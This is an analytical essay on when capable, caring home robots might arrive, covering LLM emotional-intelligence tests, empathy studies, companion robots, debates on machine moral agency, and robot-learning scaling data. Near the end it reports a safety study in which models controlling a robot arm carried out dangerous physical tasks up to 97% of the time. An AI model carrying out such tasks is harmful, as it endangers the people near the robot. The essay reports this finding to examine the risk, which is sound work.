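Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. The models included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Two of the tests involve working out what a character in a short story is probably feeling. The others involve choosing the best way to handle an emotion, either your own or somebody else's. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts to cry ten minutes before you have a meeting. The options include listening until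 he is calmer and risking being late, or cancelling the meeting and starting to discuss the handover of his projects.

Each model took every test ten times. The models beat the human average by 18 percentage points on both tests of understanding, and by 30 points on the tests of regulating your own emotions and managing a colleague's. The people in the comparison were students, university staff and online workers, so the result doesn't show that models understand distress better than experienced carers do. The right answers were based on expert judgment or psychological theories, which favours a system trained on a lot of psychology. Some of the questions are available online, and the models may have been trained on them.

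To find out whether a model could do more than answer existing questions, the team had ChatGPT-4 write its own version of each test. Then 467 people each took an original test and ChatGPT's version of it. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, but large differences on individual tests cancelled out in those averages. On one test, people scored 69% on the original and 93% on ChatGPT's version. On another, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on ChatGPT's version, which they also found less clear, so some of its "correct" answers may have been debatable.

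For a home robot, the biggest gap is that Schlegel and colleagues left out one test set's section on recognising emotion from non-verbal cues. The written stories supply clues that a robot would have to find for itself. In one, a woman at a concert feels her heart beat faster and closes her eyes, wishing the moment could last for ever. A robot standing next to her would see only that she had closed her eyes.

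Schlegel and colleagues mention in passing, citing a 2018 article, that software now recognises emotions from video, sound and text about as accurately as people do. But people often misread faces, and software that learns to match observers' labels will learn their mistakes. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her co-authors concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but also scowl for other reasons, and that the way they show a feeling varies with culture and situation.

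The man's wet eyes could mean fear, shame, pain or a draught from the window. Even a correct reading of his emotion may be too coarse to guide the robot's response. Fear and anger are both negative and agitated, so they can be close together on a grid like the one Tuttösí and colleagues use. But the man may want company if he is frightened and want the robot to go away if he is angry. The robot could ask him which he feels, and a language model would probably phrase the question well.

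The written tests also present one clear episode at a time. Schlegel and colleagues caution that real feelings are often ambiguous, that small changes to a prompt can disrupt a model's performance, and that researchers know less about how well models use what a person told them earlier. The tests came from Australia and Switzerland, and a response that suits a Swiss office might embarrass a man raised to believe that nobody should mention his tears.

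### Comfort from a machine

Most of the evidence on expressing sympathy also comes from text. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies with a total of 691 participants, who chose whether a person or an AI would write them a sympathetic message. In three studies, they imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives. They always knew whether a person or an AI had written the message.

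Participants chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's messages higher, by a margin that depended on who wrote the human ones. The AI led by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote them. Its lead fell to about 0.2 when the writers were trained crisis responders and other people whom raters had selected as highly empathetic. The lead was about 0.3 when participants described their own lives and strangers recruited online wrote the human replies. The AI's messages did not reliably beat good human ones on how authentic they felt or how connected readers felt to the writer. None of the studies compared the AI with somebody who knew the reader, such as a daughter.

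Other experiments have tested whether people find a message less empathetic when they think an AI wrote it. Wenger and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rubin and others in which an AI wrote every message but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the messages more empathetic, though less so if they suspected that the person had used AI to edit them. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people also rated medical advice as less empathic when its label named an AI, or a human working with an AI, than when it named only a human. The difference between the "human" and "AI" labels was modest, at 0.27 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen reader of "human" advice would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of "AI" advice about 58% of the time.

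The studies disagree on how much of the AI's advantage remains once people know whether a human or an AI wrote the message. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), an earlier experiment with accurate labels found that people felt equally heard by humans and AI. In the studies by Wenger and colleagues, the AI kept its advantage. One possible reason is that their participants read an AI message only if they chose to, so people who dislike the idea of a sympathetic machine rated fewer AI messages.

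A robot with a plastic hand can't hide that it is a machine, so it will probably face this penalty every time. It may still do some good, because the man often has nobody else at nine in the evening. But none of these experiments tested a robot's voice, timing or touch. Participants' average age was 19 in two of Wenger's studies and under 40 in the other two.

### Companion robots and older people

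The trials with actual robots mostly used toys that could do no housework and understood very little. *Granny and the robots*, a review of the ethics of robots in elder care, describes several. Sony's robot dog AIBO could chase a ball and display six "emotions" through its tail, movements and eyes. Paro, a furry robot seal from Japan, responds to stroking and can learn its name.

In a 2002 study by Kanamori and colleagues, older people who had regular sessions with an AIBO became less lonely and reported a better quality of life. In 2008, Banks and colleagues found that residents of long-term care facilities benefited as much from visits by an AIBO as from visits by a real dog. But as *Granny and the robots* points out, their comparison group got no such visits. If life in a care home is dull enough, almost any visitor will help. A fairer trial would compare the robot with a person who came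 to chat and hold the resident's hand for the same length of time.

Some of the benefit may also come from people talking to each other more, an effect a robot can have without understanding anyone. Wada and Shibata filmed care-home residents with Paro in 2006 and found that they talked to each other more, while physiological measurements suggested that they were less stressed. In the AIBO study, an 84-year-old man talked much more to his children once he had a robot dog to show them.

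The director of a Japanese care home told Reuters in 2007 that residents had lost interest in ifbot, a talking robot, after about a month, and that it had then spent most of two years in a corner. Ifbot relied on stored patterns of conversation. A modern language model would be far better company, so ifbot's failure is weak evidence of how long people would stay interested in a robot today. A robot's ability to comfort someone is also poor evidence that it has understood what is wrong, since even a mechanical seal can comfort people.

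### Does moral judgement need feeling?

Some philosophers would deny that a future robot was making moral decisions, even if it read the man correctly, said the right thing and acted well for years.

*In the hands of machines?* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, argues that a robot would need frailties like ours to have genuine emotional responses. People who care for someone take their hand, wipe away their tears and sometimes cry with them. The Sparrows argue that these gestures make sense because the carer can also suffer and will also die, so a machine that shares none of this can't respond appropriately.

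This argument is more convincing about friendship than about helping a man with his tablets. He needs the robot to stop, listen, find out about the dizziness and keep him from falling, all of which it could do without being mortal. If he asked whether it knew what it is like to be old, it would have to say no to be honest, but a 25-year-old carer doesn't know yet either.

In *Moral zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz makes the stronger claim that algorithms can't be moral agents, because something that has never felt pain can't understand what it means to inflict it. She compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophy, imaginary creatures that are physically just like people but have no experiences. She thinks an algorithm's values are at most items on a list with numbers for their importance. The robot agent described earlier, which learned to rank rescue above not pushing people, fits that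 description well.

The opposing view is that a machine without feelings can be moral if it responds to moral reasons. If the man's dizziness, his request for secrecy and the danger of a missed dose each change the robot's decision as they should, even in unfamiliar situations, then it is acting on those reasons whether or not it feels anything. People born unable to feel pain can still learn that hurting others is wrong, but this example doesn't settle the question, because they feel fear and grief and a robot may have no such feelings.

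The two sides disagree about whether acting for a reason requires caring about it. Véliz's supporters could reply that a thermostat also responds to the temperature, yet nobody thinks it has a reason to keep the house warm. Experiments are unlikely to settle this, but they could test whether a lack of feeling makes a practical difference. If it does, unfeeling machines should make characteristic mistakes, such as overlooking kinds of suffering that people seldom write about. Researchers could look for such mistakes without first agreeing on what moral agency is.

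Feelings don't always improve human decisions, either. Tuttösí and colleagues cite research showing that intense negative emotions can disrupt self-control. Schlegel and colleagues note that people read others less well when they are tired or in a bad mood, and sometimes prefer not to read them accurately. A robot won't lose patience because it is tired, but it may still give inconsistent answers for other reasons, as the experiments with reworded dilemmas showed.

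Mark Coeckelbergh took an intermediate position in *Moral appearances* (2010). He worried that robots that merely followed rules would be "psychopathic", but he thought engineers might one day build robots that learned to appear emotional and fully moral. He found this less troubling than it sounds because people also judge each other by appearances, without direct access to each other's feelings.

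Other researchers would rather try to give machines something like feelings. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that regulate their own condition, as living bodies regulate temperature and blood sugar, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Such a robot would have a soft body full of sensors and would have to stay within the limits it needs to keep working. Man and Damasio suggested this could give it an equivalent of feeling and a reason to care about what it does.

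The proposal gives engineers something specific to build but raises a problem for home care. A robot designed to preserve itself might head for its charger just as the man it looks after starts to fall. Its designers would also have to make it care more about him than about its battery, and self-regulation doesn't provide that. It also wouldn't be obvious whether the robot felt anything, because a machine can keep its temperature and charge within limits without experiencing anything.

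### The halting problem

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) makes a different argument against artificial moral agents, based on the limits of computation. The paper applies this argument to explicit ethical agents that learn their moral principles from examples, which would include a home robot that learned its morals from human writing.

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run for ever. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could use it to write a second program, which takes the code of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish if it were given its own code. The second program then does the opposite, running for ever if the checker's result is "finishes" and stopping if the result is "runs for ever". If the programmer gives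 the second program its own code, the checker's result is wrong either way, so such a checker can't exist.

Passamonti describes a moral decision as a computation that checks whether an action has a given moral property and is consistent with all the agent's earlier commitments. He imagines a military drone that has decided to strike an airbase. Its commitments are to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. Just before the strike, civilians gather near the target. If the drone's program never finishes reconsidering, the drone will carry out the strike it already chose. No "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee in advance that the drone would reach a new decision, so Passamonti concludes that the drone isn't a moral agent.

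The equivalent in the home might be a robot that is holding out the tablets when the man mentions that he has already taken them, and that takes so long to work out what to do that he swallows a second dose.

That danger is worth designing against, but Turing's theorem doesn't make it unavoidable. The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers can still prove that a particular program will finish, or write it so that it must. The part of π0.5 that moves the arms, for example, always stops after ten corrections. A company can limit the length of a language model's answer and add a timer that makes the robot draw back its hand if no decision arrives within half a second. Drawing back won't always be the right response, so designers would still have to choose a safe fallback for each situation.

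By Passamonti's standard, humans may not be moral agents either. He writes that a human operator would always decide, even if only to continue, but he gives no reason to believe this. People freeze, faint, or hesitate until it is too late. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, no general procedure could determine, for every brain and situation, whether the brain would reach a decision. The claim that brains do something no computer can would need separate evidence, and even if true, it wouldn't show that people always decide. It seems more sensible to ask how often an agent decides well and in time than to demand certainty.

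### What each view does to a forecast

If suitable responses are enough, the emotional part of the forecast could come true fairly soon. Models from 2024 already do well on written tests, but researchers still have to show that a robot can do as well from sight and sound, over months, while doing physical tasks. The physical work may then take longer to achieve than the emotional abilities, although Brooks's late date for a robot as attentive as a dog suggests that he would disagree.

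If a robot must feel emotions to be moral, a predicted date for moral robots is as hard to check as one for Moor's full agent. A company could announce that its robot has feelings just because the robot converses fluently. *Robots are not just tools* (Prescott, 2017) discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning about the opposite mistake, that engineers might unknowingly build machines that suffer.

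Sparrow and Sparrow think it highly unlikely that robots will be capable of genuine love or friendship in the near future, because that would require something close to an artificial person. If Passamonti is right, a machine that learns its morals from data can never be moral. He applies this conclusion even to technologies nobody has conceived yet, so faster progress in AI would make no difference.

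A forecaster who is unsure which view is right can include that doubt in the estimate. In the earlier illustration, the chance of a robot having all three abilities by 2040 was about 29%. Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance to the view that a moral agent must have feelings, and is confident that no robot will have them by 2040. The chance of a robot that counts as moral then falls to 0.6 × 29%, or about 17%, with no change in how the robot would behave.

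### Is simulated care a deception?

Sparrow and Sparrow also argue that it is wrong to give robots caring roles, however well the robots perform. They claim that robots don't care about anyone, so a person who feels loved by one must believe, perhaps unconsciously, something false about it. People want to be loved, not just to believe they are, which is why most of us would refuse to spend our lives in a machine that simulated a happier life. They conclude that the comforted person isn't really better off, and that whoever arranged the comfort has manipulated them.

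Prescott, a Sheffield psychologist, rejects the idea that the comfort depends on a false belief. He cites a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. Viewers saw characters with motives, though they knew they were watching shapes. Prescott argues that people can likewise have an authentic emotional response to a robot without believing that its mental states are like their own. He also thinks nobody can rule out in advance that machines will have real emotions, since scientists still disagree about what emotions are in humans. Prescott discloses that he is a director of a company that develops companion robots.

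Some evidence supports him. Participants in the studies by Wenger and colleagues felt heard even though they knew that an AI had written the messages they received. *Granny and the robots* cites research in which children still saw two robots as possible friends after researchers showed them the machinery. Sparrow and Sparrow could answer that these people were deceived unconsciously, but that would make their claim very difficult to test.

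Prescott's reply works best for someone who can keep both thoughts in mind, as the man in the armchair presumably can. It is much weaker for a person with dementia who thinks the robot is her late husband. Making it obvious that the robot is a machine might not help her, since people readily see minds in machines that look nothing like people. The robot might have to correct her gently, or be designed to be a less convincing companion.

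The man's feelings also don't settle what the robot's sympathy is worth. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* gives the example of a parent's empathy, whose value doesn't depend simply on whether the child believes it is genuine. This makes it harder to defend simulated care just by pointing to satisfied users, but it also means that someone's dislike of machines can't prove a machine's help is worthless.

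Sparrow and Sparrow have a more practical worry that doesn't depend on deception. They wrote that staff accounted for 75% to 80% of operating costs in Australian high-care facilities, so managers would be under pressure to replace people with robots. For some residents, the person who cleans the room is among the few people they talk to. At home, a daughter might visit less often because she knows her father has a robot for company. Sparrow and Sparrow propose asking older people themselves, after giving them time to question both roboticists and critics, and offering them realistic alternatives such as shorter visits from human carers.

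Some older people might prefer a robot to a person for certain jobs. *Granny and the robots* quotes a woman who visited her husband in hospital and found him almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. When she told the nurse, the reply was that they would have changed the sheets. He would have been better off with a machine that brought the bottle at once, without pretending to care.

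## What is the case for arrival within about ten years?

The case for a capable home robot by about 2036 depends mainly on general AI models, the large models behind chatbots. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, gives a short version of it. Once robots can reliably perform a series of dexterous movements, he told Hindustan Times, they will already have access to AI that can combine those movements into complex tasks. He thinks a robot could be assembling copies of itself in less than two years. The full argument has five premises:

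1. General models already supply much of the reasoning a home robot needs.
2. Engineers can connect that reasoning to a robot's body.
3. Robots get better at physical tasks as companies train them with more data and computing power.
4. Robot bodies are getting cheap.
5. AI is speeding up its own development.

The forecasters quoted earlier mostly expected robots to do housework within ten years and hands-on care later, so the case for the earlier date needs reasons to think they were too cautious about care.

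### How much reasoning general models supply

General models quickly got better at unfamiliar problems in 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which a model must explore an environment, work out how it behaves, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. The best model scored under 1% when ARC Prize released the test in March. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that by September, OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7%, and close to 100% with a custom adapter.

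METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimate was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer than 16 hours. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space.

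None of these tests measures conduct in a home. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to what the robot needs, because the model has to find out for itself what matters. But companies can train models on huge numbers of similar puzzles and maths problems, rewarding the right answers, because a computer can check them. They can't do the same for a decision like keeping the man's secret, because no computer can check whether it was right. Progress on these tests is therefore good evidence that robots will be able to plan chores, and weaker evidence that they will make consistent moral decisions.

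### General models in control of robots

Until recently, general models could plan a robot's steps but were poor at moving its arm. In tests Anthropic reported in July, its Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 5.5% of the tasks in a well-known robot-arm benchmark, while a specialised model scored 86%. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that when the independent testers Robocurve asked models to put a block in a bowl, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%.

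According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra uses camera images to choose where the gripper should go, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles. The arm that painted the Golden Gate Bridge cost about $150. In another demonstration, researchers showed Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and it copied the task on its first attempt.

These results suggest that a model can apply what it has learned elsewhere to controlling a robot arm, without special robot training. They don't show that it could safely steady a man who is getting out of a chair. Astra fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 attempts, and it pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. When it controlled a four-legged robot's legs directly, the robot walked for only five seconds.

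Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that its lead came from tasks that need some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. Astra struggled with precise movements, and it might not have led if the benchmark had included a couple more tasks that require them.

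Two tests from November 2026 are closer to housework. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that nine models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code, while separate software kept it balanced. The newest version of Astra, GPT-6.2, scored 71 out of 100, which is fast progress from the 46 scored by the version OpenAI had released in September. But none of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they put a total of five dishes in the rack. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after the researchers had told them it was fragile.

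The other test, Robots' Last Exam, uses whole jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café. According to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, no model finished any of the 16 jobs when controlling a simulated robot with a realistic body. With grippers that could float freely, the best model finished five. A realistic body is therefore a serious obstacle, but the models also have trouble with long jobs, since the same model completed 46 of 80 short tasks when the testers set up each one separately.

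Astra's slowness may be easier to fix than its clumsiness. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Robocurve gave Astra better control software for standing three bottles upright, without changing the model. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Another solution is to build a large general model into a fast robot controller. *ScaleVLA* (2026) did this with a model of 552 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The system still controlled a robot with delays of under a second. It plugged in a charger more reliably than a version built on a 2-billion-parameter model, but it needed more hardware.

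A more serious objection is that general knowledge can't replace experience in many homes. When Physical Intelligence retrained its π0.5 model without the pictures and text from the web, the rate at which the robot followed instructions about unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 80%. When the company instead removed data from stationary robots in many other homes, the rate fell to 33%. Experience of varied places, which companies can't download, helped far more than web knowledge.

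### What more data can buy

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a model's errors fall as its size, data or computing power increases. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that the errors of language models follow a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by about the same fraction. Companies could therefore estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it.

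Four recent projects trained robot models on different amounts of data and measured how often the robots succeeded. They are *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), *WLA³* (2026), *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) and a Dyna Robotics model described in Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. The tasks differ, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

| Project | Training data varied | Success with least data | Success with most data |
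|---|---|---|---|
| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 hours | 17.1% | 44.1% |
| *WLA³* | 5,000 to 20,000 hours | 57.6% | 81.9% |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | None to 20,000 hours | 26% | 75% |
| Dyna, in Topic Queue | 1,000 to 1 million hours of human video | 20% | 53% |

More data helped every time. The Xiaomi result is the most relevant to homes, because its robots put shoes away, packed bags, organised tables and tidied sofas in places, and with objects, that they had not seen in training. It also allows a rough extrapolation. The failure rate fell from 47% with about 2,500 hours of data to 25% with 20,000 hours. That is three doublings, each of which removed about 19% of the failures:

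failure rate ≈ 25% × (hours ÷ 20,000)^(−0.3)

If the same formula held far beyond the experiment, the robots would need about 4 million hours of data to cut the failure rate to 5%, and about 800 million hours to cut it to 1%. Bigger models might reduce the data needed. Xiaomi's success rate rose from 61% to 79% as the model grew from about 3 billion to 10 billion parameters.

Companies are collecting data fast enough to make 4 million hours plausible. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that people in 108 countries use to contribute videos of everyday tasks. Figure says it processes 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, collecting 4 million hours would take about three months, and 800 million would take about 50 years. This comparison overstates the value of video, because Xiaomi used recordings from handheld grippers, whose movements are easier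 to transfer to a robot than those of a bare hand.

Other companies collect data in people's homes or in imitations of them. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, a landlord with more than 100,000 homes. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, offers a free three-hour first clean by a cleaner covered in sensors. Later visits start at $10 an hour, presumably because a second recording of the same home is worth less. In Shanghai, AgiBot runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people control robots remotely in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. One robotics executive told Hindustan Times that 10,000 working robots could collect data much faster than YouTube gains videos.

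But hours are a crude measure. *Physical AI* points out that robot recordings are so similar that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data, and language models gain little from more than about four passes through the same text. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) adds that a robot's actions change what happens to it next. A video of a carer handing over a glass doesn't show what would have happened if she had let go too soon.

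To support a ten-year forecast, a scaling law would have to predict how often a robot fails at whole tasks in unfamiliar homes, including the rare failures that hurt someone. Current laws mostly predict something easier. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted curves to models of up to 2 billion parameters, then checked which curve best predicted the results of models with 4 and 8 billion. This is a good test of a scaling law, but the results measured how accurately the models predicted what would happen next, not whether a robot finished a chore.

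Researchers disagree about whether smaller movement errors go with greater success at tasks. *EgoScale* (2026) found that a model's errors in predicting human movements closely tracked how well real robots completed tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the average error in a robot's movements did not reliably predict success. Its experiments, all in simulation, also show how much the value of data depends on the task. To halve its failures at putting a peg into a hole, a robot needed about 2.6 times as many demonstrations when the clearance was 10 mm, and nearly 40 times as many when it was 4 mm.

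They also found a limit, about 2.4 mm in the peg task, that the robot could not get past with any number of demonstrations. Better sensors or better teachers moved the limit, so companies may have to improve the robot's body as well as its training.

Individual skills can also improve suddenly or not at all. Dyna's robots never managed to turn a key in a lockbox after training on up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time after a million. In *GE-Act 2.0*, the robots failed all 240 attempts at a skill called "Zip", however much data they had. Forecasters therefore can't use a smoothly rising average to predict when a robot will learn a particular skill, such as doing up an old man's cardigan.

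*Teach and Grow* (2026) identifies another gap. Existing scaling laws mostly describe training before a robot goes into use, or extra computing during one task. They don't predict how quickly a robot will build lasting skills from months of its own experience in one household.

### Cheaper bodies

The average price of humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% in two years, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. The average fell partly because customers were buying smaller robots, so the drop overstates how fast a comparable robot got cheaper. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, all full-size H1s. The company then introduced the smaller G1, which started at 85,000 yuan according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*.

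The roboticist Ludovic Righetti offers a fairer comparison: one of his first humanoids cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and he says an equivalent Chinese machine now costs about $50,000. That is an average fall of about 14% a year over 20 years. Small models are far cheaper. Unitree's R1 was selling for about $4,090 in mid-2026, according to Humanoid Guide's *China humanoid prices plunge as Unitree cites 72% drop*.

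Price probably won't keep capable robots out of homes. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would find a large market at around $20,000, the price 1X already charges for NEO. However, the cheapest humanoids are mostly used for performances, and a robot that can wash and lift people will need stronger joints and more sensitive hands. Jianghao Huo, a technology chief at the Chinese appliance maker Dreame, gives cost as one reason large-scale use in homes is more than two to three years away (The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*).

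The AI may also cost more than the robot's body. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a test by the data company Toloka in which Astra controlled a two-armed robot for about $5 per attempt. At that price, ten tasks a day would cost over $18,000 a year, nearly as much as a new NEO. But running AI models could quickly get cheaper. Robocurve's new control software cut the average cost of standing up the three bottles from $164 to under $13.

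### Can AI research speed up physical testing?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind these figures. In the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Both companies sell the models they describe, but even if their claims are somewhat inflated, AI is doing far more of this work than it was a year ago.

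Faster software research speeds up only part of robot development. Suppose a company needs twelve months to produce a better robot, eight for software and four for physical tests. If AI made the software work ten times faster, the cycle would take 4.8 months, so progress would be only two and a half times as fast.

AI could shorten the physical tests too. 1X has trained a model that predicts what its robot's cameras would show after each action, and uses it to compare versions of the robot's software. The company reports that the model's results correlate highly with real tests. Huxiu describes a researcher who gave Astra recordings of a real robot, which Astra used to build a simulation of the scene for testing movements. With such simulations, engineers could reject bad versions without using a robot.

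Simulations leave out conditions that nobody thought to include. Fauna Robotics had taught its robot to walk on almost every surface, but one very rough carpet tripped it up, so the team bought a lot of carpets. An AI researcher could have simulated that carpet in minutes, but only after somebody had discovered the problem.

Testing a robot on ordinary chores need not take long. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that if a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, its true success rate could be from about 80% to 96%. Estimating the rate to within about two percentage points takes 1,030 trials. If each trial takes five minutes, one robot running nonstop could finish them in under four days.

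Injuries are harder to test for because they should be rare. A company with 1,000 robots could match the 9,000 days of the trial suggested earlier in just over a week, but it would first have to be confident enough to leave that many robots with frail people. If AI lets the company release new software every week, it will also keep replacing the system it has just tested. Some harms, such as a daughter visiting less often after a year, take time to appear however many robots there are.

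### Which premises carry the conclusion?

The ten-year case requires general reasoning to work through a robot's body, and robot learning to go from usually succeeding to succeeding almost every time. Physical Intelligence says that training a robot on demonstrations until it succeeds half the time is not hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. Similarly, the Xiaomi extrapolation suggests that 95% success at simple chores is achievable within ten years, but that 99% may need better methods as well as more data. Robots wouldn't have to become much cheaper, since a family could lease a $50,000 robot or share one with neighbours. Nor is it strictly necessary for AI to speed up research, because ten more years of robot learning at the 2026 pace might be enough.

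Even if all five premises are true, a robot that makes moral decisions also needs a general model that acts on its good judgement when it controls a body. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports a safety study in which leading models connected to a robot arm carried out dangerous physical tasks up to 97% of the time. A test with a doll and a robot arm is very different from the case of the man in his chair, and companies may be able to train this behaviour out quickly. But the study suggests that a model can become much better at physical tasks without becoming better at refusing dangerous ones.

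## Which limits of machine learning speak for longer timelines?

Machine learning has trouble with several things a care robot must do. The robot has to work in homes its makers have never seen, handle objects it can barely feel, and go for years without a serious mistake. It also has to learn right and wrong from people who disagree, and remember a promise it made last month. More data should help with unfamiliar homes and with much of the handling. Rare errors, moral disagreement and learning on the job may also need new methods, and nobody can use the amount of training video to predict when those will arrive.

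### Why a robot can fail in the next home

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those where it is used. Suppose nearly every door in a robot's training data has its handle on the left. Training adjusts the model until its movements match the recorded ones, and "reach left" matches them almost as well as "find the handle". If the model learns to reach left, it will still score well in training, and the problem will appear only when the robot gets to a door with the handle on the right.

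Something like this may have happened in *MolmoB0T* (2026). The robot learned to open doors in simulation and then tried three real ones. It was less reliable at gripping two handles on the right-hand side, possibly because that position was rare in its training data.

A robot's own mistakes also cause some of the shift away from its training data. Demonstrations mostly show people doing a job well, so they contain few examples of problems such as a drawer that has jammed halfway. A small mistake can put the robot in a situation it has hardly any training for, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake.

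In simulation, very small changes to a task can make robot models fail. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested three models on a popular set of tasks that such models complete over 90% of the time. When the researchers moved the objects or slightly altered the task, the models almost always failed, though π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects. The other two models never succeeded on that group.

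*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an Nvidia model on four simulated kitchen jobs, such as washing lettuce, that it could already do at least 60% of the time, then repeated the same attempts with one thing changed. Turning an external camera by up to 6 degrees lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points, and so did a slight blur. Another camera change turned four successes into failures and four failures into successes, out of 80 attempts, so the success rate stayed the same. Someone who knocked a camera while dusting would not know which chores it would affect.

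Robots have even more trouble with jobs they haven't trained on. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LocoManiLab*, trained twelve models to control a simulated humanoid doing jobs around the house. The best model succeeded 80% of the time at jobs it had trained on, and 25% of the time at new jobs in familiar rooms. When the job and the room were both new, no model succeeded more than 15.5% of the time. Each model learned only 50 jobs at a time, so a company with much more varied data should see a smaller drop.

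Real robots have similar trouble. In September and October 2026, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. In each of 5,699 comparisons, two systems tried the same job in the same place without training for it. General models did about as well as models built for robots, but none of the eight could complete such jobs reliably.

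The best reason for optimism is the earlier finding that π0.5, trained in 104 locations, did about as well as a model that had trained in the test rooms. Black and colleagues gave each version the same number of distinct training examples, so the improvement came from variety rather than volume. Varied data is also getting easier to collect, as Figure says that every 1,000 hours of video it collects covers 116 environments.

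Adding more data of the same kind helps much less. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) tested software that recognises animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. Training it on four times as many photographs from the same places raised its accuracy in new places only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Its accuracy was about the same whether the photographs came from one place or ten, so a small amount of variety may help very little.

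When Black and colleagues trained a model only on data from the 104 locations, without the web data or the recordings from other kinds of robot, it did much worse than the full model. The full model also got better at handling familiar kinds of object faster than unfamiliar ones. Distribution shift therefore looks like a limit that more varied data can reduce, though nobody knows how much variety would cover the most unusual 1% of homes. If outsiders chose 100 homes and a robot failed no more often there in its first week than in the homes it had trained in, that would be good evidence that the limit had gone.

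### Movements that nobody has recorded

Language models could learn from existing text, but no comparable archive of robot movements exists. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. A robot needs video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest such dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, collected in under a year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

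Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, did not mean this as a forecast. Data collection is already speeding up, and 10,000 robots working eight hours a day would record 100,000 years of data in 30 years. With 100,000 robots, it would take three years. No one knows whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Most robot models start from a model that can already recognize a cup. A child can carry a glass of water after only five years of experience, although she also relies on abilities inherited through evolution.

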